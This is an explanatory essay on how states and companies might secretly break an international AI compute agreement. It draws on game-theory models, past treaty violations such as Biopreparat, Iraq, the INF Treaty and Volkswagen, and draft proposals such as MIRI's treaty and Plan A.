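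The best reply is that superintelligence is dangerous, but a rival might build it anyway. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then choose the 10% risk. An agreement would change that choice only if it reduced the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10%, so the argument depends on how well verification works.

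*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes two people who doubt that an agreement to limit AI could work well enough, and disagrees with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence doesn't apply here, because a country under nuclear attack can still fire its own missiles, while a country that had kept its promise not to build superintelligence would have nothing to respond with.

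Katzke and Futerman answer that a rival would notice the data centres, the power use and the movements of researchers. They also expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. The second claim is doubtful because ordinary commercial models also become more capable step by step. A government could do most of the work openly, within the limit, and hide only the last part.

The argument also holds only if leaders believe in the danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it can't add four-digit numbers. A leader who believed the second claim, or who trusted his own scientists to keep control, would not see the danger. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that fear of a rival does not by itself justify a race, but they do not show that a state would keep an agreement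 it could secretly break.

### How beliefs change the incentive

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the effect of belief about danger in a formula much like the one for deterrence. Let W be the value of winning with an AI under control, D the harm from losing control, and q the chance of losing control. If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only when q is below W/(W + D). For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 10%. Above it, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides can rationally hold back. The chance of disaster deters a government in the same way as the chance of detection, except that the government cannot lower it by hiding the project better.

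The incentive to cheat also depends on how much more the winner gains than the loser. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. Each has a 50% chance of being first if both choose the same speed, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c.

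Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. If the shared cost is 10, each country prefers to accelerate, whatever the other does. If it is 30, each prefers to be careful as long as the other is. If countries believe that even a few months' lead would become permanent, A − B becomes very large and they are more likely to face a prisoner's dilemma.

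A short lead may not last. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that spies would soon copy the leader's methods, or that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. In Gan's main example, a trailing country that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts development and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. Cheating would then benefit the trailing country only if it could do something useful with its temporary lead.

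Suspicion can make a state cheat even if it would prefer to obey. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back would not reduce it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point about those two countries: if Beijing held its developers back while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. A false accusation could therefore do as much damage as a real violation. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, does not expect perfect verification and would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, with serious enough consequences, that obeying becomes the rational choice.

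A trailing state usually has more reason to cheat than a leading one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare states that either pause or race, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-takes-all race in which the stronger side usually wins. Each threshold is how bad losing control must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to prefer pausing.

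| State's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Racing against a paused rival raises the leader's chance of winning from 90% to about 98%, but the trailing state's from 10% to 33%. If both states think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. Fear of a racing rival is most dangerous when the two are level, because neither will pause alone unless it thinks losing control would be about nine times as bad as winning would be good.

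The trailing state's temptation to cheat grows as a pause goes on. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A trailing country that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start needs only 5.7 months two years later, so monitors have less time to notice cheating. In this example, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth to either country after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months.

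The models give different results on whether repeated dealings help cooperation. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when the decisive breakthrough seems far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared catastrophic risks that build up over time.

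All these results follow from payoffs the modellers chose. The models also treat each state as one person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that this leaves out politics: a president who faces an election in two years may value a quick success more than the country does, and an agency that wants a bigger budget may value it even more. The models are of limited use for comparing states with companies. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that governments decide how fast their companies go, so a company in their model cannot cheat on its own.

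### Four kinds of violator

The line between a state and a company is often blurred, so it is more useful to distinguish four actors, three of which are forms of state-backed programme.

| Violator | What its own government does | Who could realistically stop it |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Runs the project | Other states |
| Company under state direction | Orders or pays for the project | Other states, or the company if it refuses |
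| Company the state chooses not to see | Avoids finding out, or keeps quiet | Other states, or the government if exposure becomes too costly |
| Company hiding from its own state | Knows nothing and would object | Its own government |

A state agency, such as a military laboratory, has the security motive and the full protection of secrecy law. But it is probably short of chips and experienced staff, and it may attract attention when it tries to get them.

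A company under state direction already owns the chips, employs the researchers and has an ordinary explanation for its electricity use, while the government supplies the motive and the legal protection. This combination is probably the hardest to deter. Its main weakness is that many of the company's staff joined a commercial firm and did not agree to work on a secret state project. The company may also have foreign customers and investors to lose, so other countries can hurt it in ways they can't hurt an army.

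When a state deliberately overlooks a company's violation, it gives no orders and leaves little evidence of its role. The company breaks the limit for profit, and the government gets a stronger national industry. If another country exposes the project, ministers can express surprise and fine the company. Deniability reduces the government's loss, L, so even a modest gain can be tempting. With an invented gain of 20 and a loss of 5, only a detection probability above 80% would deter it. The government would still breach a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, but the accuser would have to prove that it knew about the run or should have known.

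National laws work best against a company that hides a training run from its own government. The government has the power to stop the run and a good reason to do so, since it could lose the agreement over the violation. Other countries may find it hard to tell whether the government knows about the run, because a satellite image of the building looks the same either way. They can learn more by telling the government what they have found and watching how quickly it acts.

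## What past violations by states and companies show

No international limit on AI compute exists yet, so no state has broken one. But states and companies have secretly broken limits on weapons, chemicals and car emissions. The table compares six cases, the first four of which were violations by governments.

| Case | People involved | How they hid it | Time before exposure | What exposed it | What followed |
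|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 to 40,000 | Civilian medicine plants | 15 years | A defector | Private pressure, no penalty |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Thousands | Secret sites, some beside inspected ones | About 9 years | Inspections after a lost war | Forced disarmament and sanctions |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | Not public | Undeclared sites and imports | About 17 years | An exile group, then inspectors | Sanctions, then a deal that failed |
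| Russian cruise missile | Not public | Tests that each looked legal | About 6 years | American intelligence | The treaty collapsed |
| CFC-11 from eastern China | Unknown number of small firms | Unregistered production | About 5 years | Air sampling | China closed illegal plants |
| Volkswagen diesel cars | Prosecutors charged dozens | Software that recognised tests | About 7 years | Road tests by a university | Over €30 billion in costs, prison terms |

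### Four states that hid weapons work

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency whose institutes and factories officially made medicines. Many of them did make medicines, which provided an innocent explanation for the staff and equipment. Even Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute of about 400 people in Leningrad, had expected to develop vaccines. He realised only after it opened in 1981 that he was part of a weapons programme.

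Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme since 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989, on his first trip abroad, Pasechnik went to the British embassy in Paris and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had thought. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who let foreign inspectors tour four sites in 1991. They found stripped laboratories and freshly cleaned tanks. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but outsiders have never been able to confirm that all of it stopped.

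Iraq was a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, and did some of the work next to buildings that the inspectors visited. One method used huge electromagnets, a technique from the Manhattan Project that few people abroad were looking for.

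The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. A defector described the magnets, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away. The government held back many records until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government then handed over a large archive before he could reveal its contents.

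*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) examines why inspectors missed secret nuclear programmes. Ordinary IAEA agreements failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had designed these agreements to catch a state taking nuclear material from a declared site, and no state has tried to take a significant quantity from one. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that has pursued a weapon while applying the protocol. This is encouraging, but few states have tested the protocol.

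Iran hid much of its nuclear work while staying fairly close to the rules. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied, correctly, that its agreement at the time required it to declare the plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors then found that Iran had breached the agreement by importing uranium and carrying out experiments without reporting them. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it knew the three countries had found it.

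Iran suspended uranium enrichment for a while, resumed it under sanctions, and accepted strict limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with it. Iran then expanded its enrichment, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021) describes its verification as the strictest of any nuclear arms agreement up to then. However, inspectors could visit only declared sites, and their visits ended in 2001.

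According to American officials, Russia then tested a new cruise missile in two ways that each looked legal. It fired the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It also fired the missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and later said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, and Russia kept the missile.

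Russia still denies the violation, and most of the American evidence is secret. NATO governments with access to some of it agreed with the United States, which makes the accusation more credible, but they are American allies.

### Two violations by companies

CFC-11 is a gas once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, so countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end nearly all production by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling too slowly, which suggested that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 of them said they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap.

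In 2019 another team combined measurements from South Korea and Japan with wind models and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was roughly half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

Chinese officials at first said they had found only small amounts of illegal production. They later inspected more than a thousand firms and closed illegal plants, and a court jailed the head of a foam company. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their earlier level. There is no evidence that the national government wanted the production, although some local officials may have ignored it.

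Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could tell from signs such as speed and steering when a car was being tested for emissions. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company needed few people to cheat because it only had to change the software and regulators always ran the same test.

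The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the cheating almost by accident. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. Engineers at West Virginia University drove three cars with portable measuring equipment, and the two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen gave American regulators false technical explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, when the regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. An employee had already told California officials the truth, against instructions from superiors.

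The United States imposed $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and jailed two Volkswagen employees. Germany ordered a recall and fined the company €1 billion, but its courts took until 2023 to convict the former head of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, of fraud, and until 2025 to convict four former Volkswagen managers. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but European authorities did little about it. National regulators may have been reluctant to damage an important industry.

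### How often states keep arms control treaties

Well-known violations make treaties look less reliable than they are, because treaties that states keep attract little attention. Baker finds only one allegation of a secret and serious breach across the three American-Russian arms treaties with extensive verification, and it concerns the INF Treaty. Neither side is widely thought to have kept far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed.

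One of these treaties, New START, capped long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. The American arms control envoy, who had little reason to favor Russia, listed nine Russian compliance failures to The Washington Times (2020) but said that Russia was complying with New START. Both governments acted openly as the treaty came to an end. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* recounts that Donald Trump later declined Vladimir Putin's offer to keep the main limits for another year.

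States have largely kept the bans on nuclear tests too. Baker found no clear and prominent violation, even of the comprehensive ban that has never entered into force. American officials have since alleged that China carried out a secret test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American tests.

States found some of these limits easy to obey. They left underground tests out of the 1963 ban partly because they could not agree on inspections. A 2002 treaty on long-range weapons had no verification provisions of its own, and its limits officially applied for only one day. American intelligence agencies could not be confident of detecting violations, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. States will usually comply with a treaty that requires only what they already intend to do, so their compliance is poor evidence that a government would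 obey a limit it badly wants to escape.

The NPT requires more of its members. *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow 2014) counts 16 states with active nuclear weapons programmes since 1968, excluding the five that the treaty allows to have such weapons. Nine of the 16 belonged to the treaty at some point during their programmes, and one of the nine, North Korea, built a bomb after leaving. A dataset that Baker uses has only seven violators, apparently because it leaves out Taiwan and Romania. Nine is about 5% of the treaty's roughly 190 members, but the rate must be much higher among states with both the ability and a strong reason to build a weapon.

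Researchers have tried to measure how much the treaty itself limited proliferation. The think tank CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies, of which six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to join. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by signing, so members would be less likely to seek them even if the treaty had no effect.

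Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty each year, then compared members with similar non-members. The yearly chance of pursuing a nuclear weapon was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. This is good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, but a government that secretly wants a bomb hides the information the researchers would need to match it properly.

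Violations may also spread. Kaplow argues that many states comply only if enough others do, so each discovered violation can lead another state to cheat, while a record of compliance encourages more of it. His data on the NPT support this. No new state started a nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s, after South Africa had given up its bombs and Argentina and Brazil had ended their programmes, though the end of the Cold War could also explain some of that.

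A researcher who had reviewed studies of many treaties told Nautilus that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms appeared to make treaties more effective. Treaties with fewer than about five parties also seemed more effective, which is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that began with the United States and China.

How long a treaty lasts is a poor measure of whether states comply with it. Budlong finds that agreements without verification can last longer than those with it, but states probably demand verification where they trust each other least. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) lists 29 agreements on conventional forces since 1919, ten of them still in force. One of the ten is the 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia, which the Georgian government still accuses Russia of violating.

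All these counts leave out undiscovered violations. If investigators find half of all secret nuclear programmes, there are about nine violators beyond the nine known ones. Nobody knows the real proportion. Governments also keep some discoveries secret. The State Department (2020) noted that some findings of violations appear only in the classified versions of its compliance report.

Published accusations also need careful reading, because the accuser often has an interest in the result. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the Trump administration used the US government's report on treaty compliance to justify leaving treaties. In 2010 Russia published its own list of alleged American violations. *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis* (Ford, 2010) dismissed the list as "a rambling mess", though Ford also criticised the American report of that year.

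### Insiders and measurements

Insiders were most useful against secret weapons programmes. Pasechnik revealed the scale of Biopreparat, and defectors helped inspectors twice in Iraq. A senior nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA fled Taiwan, an American partner, in 1988, and the United States then made Taiwan's government close its weapons programme within weeks. These insiders could explain what a building was for, which is hard to learn from a photograph of the outside.

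However, a large staff does not guarantee a leak, so it would be unwise to rely on size alone to expose a programme. Biopreparat employed at least 30,000 people at its height and ran for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, which is one decisive leak in up to 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a programme with 1,000 staff would have only about a 0.2% chance of a leak each year, compared with 63% under the invented rate of one in a thousand per person used earlier. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case. Soviet conditions were also extreme, since many employees did not know the real purpose of their work and few could travel. AI researchers in an open society would probably leak far more often.

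Large programmes can also confuse outside analysts. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programmes with what historians now know. British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, but less often for larger and more complex programmes. Since the 1960s, the agencies underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they overestimated it, so the exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 were unusual.

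Friendly relations don't ensure early discovery either. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* recounts that the United States noticed Israel's Dimona nuclear complex more than five years after Israel had decided to build it. The NPT did not yet exist, so Israel was not breaking it.

Measurements exposed both company violations and one of the Soviet ones. In 1983, American satellites spotted an enormous radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. Measurements work best when the violation produces something unusual that outsiders can observe without permission. CFC-11 drifted to monitoring stations in other countries, and anyone could test a Volkswagen on a public road. Permitted AI training runs use electricity and give off heat just as forbidden ones do, so those signs would not by themselves reveal a violation.

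Inspectors and intelligence agencies can make each other more effective. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspections coincided with better intelligence estimates, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. Their presence made it harder to do secret work nearby. Inspectors often need a tip from an intelligence agency to know where to look, and they can make the agency's suspicions more credible.

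### Cheating, hiding and punishment

These cases give little support to the claim that states cheat more often than companies. They cover only a few violators who got caught, and nobody has counted the companies that considered cheating and decided against it. The governments wanted military strength or security and the companies wanted to save money, but both kept cheating for years and lied when challenged.

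States were better than companies at hiding violations, but did not always hide them for longer. The Soviet and Iranian programmes stayed secret for 15 years or more, while the Russian missile stayed secret for about as long as Volkswagen's software. States and companies differed more clearly in how long they held out once outsiders had grounds for suspicion. Soviet officials kept blaming contaminated meat for ten years after the anthrax leak, and no foreign government could search the laboratory. Volkswagen held out for about 16 months after the road tests, because it needed the regulators' permission to sell its next cars.

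The cases differed most in how violators were punished. American authorities could make Volkswagen pay and send some of its employees to prison. The Soviet Union faced no penalty for Biopreparat, and Russia lost only a treaty that its leaders already disliked. Iraq suffered terribly, but it had invaded Kuwait and lost a war before inspectors uncovered most of its nuclear programme. The penalty for a state can therefore range from nothing to invasion, and it depends more on the state's power and its other disputes than on the violation.

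Detection may do little if nobody can agree on a response. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the inspections succeeded because they gave other governments credible evidence to act on, and that the IAEA never had enforcement power. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but a state deciding whether to accept a limit will also care whether its rival ends up with the weapon.

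Governments may also hold back from accusing a violator. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often tolerates violations to protect a treaty and the negotiations around it. The quiet handling of Biopreparat fits this argument, since the British government did not let Pasechnik speak publicly until 1993. Governments can also have honest reasons to hesitate. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2018) points out that parties can disagree completely about whether something is a violation.

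The National Institute for Public Policy's earlier study, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021), asked the same 12 questions about the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar and about violations by Germany between the world wars, Iraq and North Korea. The radar case shows that firm pressure can work. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the United States told Moscow that it would conclude no further agreements on strategic weapons unless the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, because it wanted those agreements more than it wanted the radar.

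China made a similar choice about CFC-11. It lost little by closing some small chemical plants, and protecting them would have damaged its reputation. A government would be much less willing to give up an advanced AI project if its armed forces valued the results.

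## Choosing what an agreement limits and whom it binds

The more a limit burdens a government, the more that government gains by secretly breaking it, so an agreement's terms affect how much cheating its inspectors have to deal with. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) points out that whether states accept an agreement can also depend on whether they can tell that others are complying. Someone designing a limit therefore has to choose the terms and the checks together.

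### What to limit

Most drafts limit training compute. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, consisted mainly of such a limit, but also called for emergency plans and talks on an agency to enforce it.

A ban on large training runs leaves a gap, because a developer can train a finished model further. This stage, called post-training, can add a lot of ability for little compute. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would instead require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable. The licensing rule covers more, but someone has to predict a change's effect before the developer makes it.

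A limit on chip speed is easier to check than a limit on training runs. An inspector can count the chips in a building in a day, whereas measuring a training run requires knowing what the chips did for weeks. But a speed limit also restricts harmless work, including running existing models for customers.

A limit on capabilities targets the danger most directly. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would pause development once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger might sign this, since it would give up little until then. However, most of these institutes belong to governments. An institute that tested its own country's military model would report to the people who wanted to keep the model, and a rival country's institute could disagree about the same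 results. The dangerous model might also already exist by the time anyone called for a pause.

Some proposals would restrict research as well as compute. The mildest option would let states train what they like as long as they declare large runs.

### Where to set the threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four focus on verification and don't set numerical limits. The table shows the other four, which include *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts the proposals' limits on computing speed into H100-equivalents.

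| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
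| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

Miotti and colleagues would allow training runs a thousand times larger than Scher and colleagues would, but the work for inspectors would differ much less. Under the looser limit, inspectors would still need to find every cluster of about 100 H100s, which is only six times the cluster size in Scher and colleagues' draft.

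A low threshold affects many more people. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and runs at 40% utilisation, 10^22 operations cost about $21,000, 10^24 cost about $2.1 million and 10^27 cost about $2.1 billion. Many university departments could afford $21,000, so under the strictest draft a lot of harmless projects would need the inspectors' approval. A ban at 10^27 would directly affect only a few companies and governments, which makes it easier to negotiate.

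A high threshold gives less warning, however. A state could lawfully train a model with 9 × 10^26 operations and then, with 100,000 H100s, pass 10^27 in another month. A low threshold leaves a margin for error, because a state that slightly exceeds 10^24 may escape notice but is still far from 10^27. But inspectors cannot reliably catch small violations, and a rule may not last if every state suspects the others of breaking it.

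The threshold also has to fall over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell threefold each year, an illustrative rate, a threshold of 10^27 would have to drop to 10^24 within about six years to keep covering the same abilities. At a tenfold rate, the drop would take three years. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the same amount of compute to fit into smaller buildings as chips improve, and new methods may let developers spread a training run across distant sites or consumer hardware.

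A check stops working below a certain level of compute, which Koopmanschap and Barten call its enforcement breaking point. Searches for hidden data centres would fail first, while monitoring known ones and tracking new chips would hold up better. An agreement can therefore work only while a dangerous training run needs more compute than a state can hide. This is a good argument for starting early and for slowing research that reduces the compute needed.

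Someone also needs the power to lower the threshold. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves comparable details to the IAEA. The draft includes specific numbers only to make the text more concrete. An agency could change a number faster than governments could amend a treaty. But if every change needed both American and Chinese consent, either country could block it. Without that requirement, each would fear that the other might use the threshold to hold it back.

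### Who signs and who checks

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, not superintelligence. They suggest that the United States and China could start an agreement by themselves but could not sustain one for decades.

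Some countries matter because of their role in making chips. Inspectors could hardly track new chips without help from the Netherlands, home of ASML, or from Taiwan, home of TSMC. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would not accept it as a party, so TSMC's factories there would need some other legal arrangement.

The parties can inspect each other or leave the job to an international agency. Under the INF Treaty on missiles, they inspected each other (Uppsala University, 2026). For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Rivals have strong reasons to look hard for violations, but they also have reasons to spy, and other countries may not believe their accusations. An agency such as the IAEA is more credible to outsiders and can serve many members,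 but it depends on governments for money and access.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would use both methods. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, while the United States and China kept the right to gather their own evidence. The two countries would form an Executive Council to govern the agreement, and could later admit other powerful states to it. Smaller members would have little say, but this reflects which countries could build the restricted systems.

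The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people go on using today's AI. Members would gather their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would remain legal. *Article IV* of the version published with the book would require permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before each one, the member state would send an international agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute. Agency staff could examine the data under supervision, and could refuse permission if they could not see enough of it. They would also approve in advance any small changes the developer might want to make.

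The drafters expect and have planned for secret violations, but they acknowledge that detection does not prevent a state from cheating openly. A member could expel the inspectors and start training on chips it already had. It would need about ten months to reach 10^27 operations with 100,000 H100s, and one month with a million. The other members would have that long to respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities if other methods failed.

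The same measures could apply to a state that never joined. Members would refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and would offer it security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure if it signed. Members need not act against outsiders themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. An outsider would thus face penalties for breaking a rule it never accepted, and might reasonably object, especially if it had no say in the rule.

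Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and they want a text ready in case it appears. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) likewise suggests that rapid progress may become feasible only in a crisis. There is some public unease to build on. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by The Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though wanting slower development does not imply support for a halt that might last decades.

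States have restricted technologies before, for example through arms control and the Montreal Protocol. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a member of the MIRI team cites these precedents against the common criticism that such a halt is unthinkable, but does not claim that they make the proposal normal or easy. No earlier treaty restricted a technology that so many industries expected to depend on.

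A more serious objection is that the halt has no fixed end and might collapse before anyone solved the safety problem. Development could then resume with better chips and less trust. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt should last until the danger has passed. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including that a research field has succeeded for years in making AI systems safe and that there is broad agreement that its methods work. These conditions give members something to aim for, but they don't make the agreement more likely to survive a change of government.

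They also propose reaching the full agreement in stages. But in the version published with the book, the drafters advise against starting with steps that only preserve the option of a later halt, because they think the situation is already out of hand.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks a long halt would probably fail, so it proposes slowing development instead. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States makes good decisions and everyone else behaves realistically. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

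Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan for the United States and China to take joint control of the supply of new chips and place auditors in the factories. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text. The two countries would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. The planners expect to find all but 1.5% of existing chips.

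Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train and sell models in these data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans, then spend years using those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Change is slower than in an uncontrolled race, but economic output still more than doubles in some years, and according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

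The planners chose this pace partly because of cheating. They assume that each side hides as many chips as it can, and they calculate that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They want to finish before then, and they also doubt that the agreement would last much longer. Alexander points to the end of New START and of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

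Open cheating is a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's agreement, because compute keeps growing under Plan A and a state that expelled the auditors could quickly train a forbidden model. The planners' answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes this as placing or building the large data centres so that the other side could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed.

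Other countries join later, as observers with little voting power. In return for following the rules, they get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander considers their participation useful but not strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country could do much with AI on its own. That may be true of training, but the plan also depends on factories in other countries, and he assumes that their governments will do what the US or Chinese government tells them.

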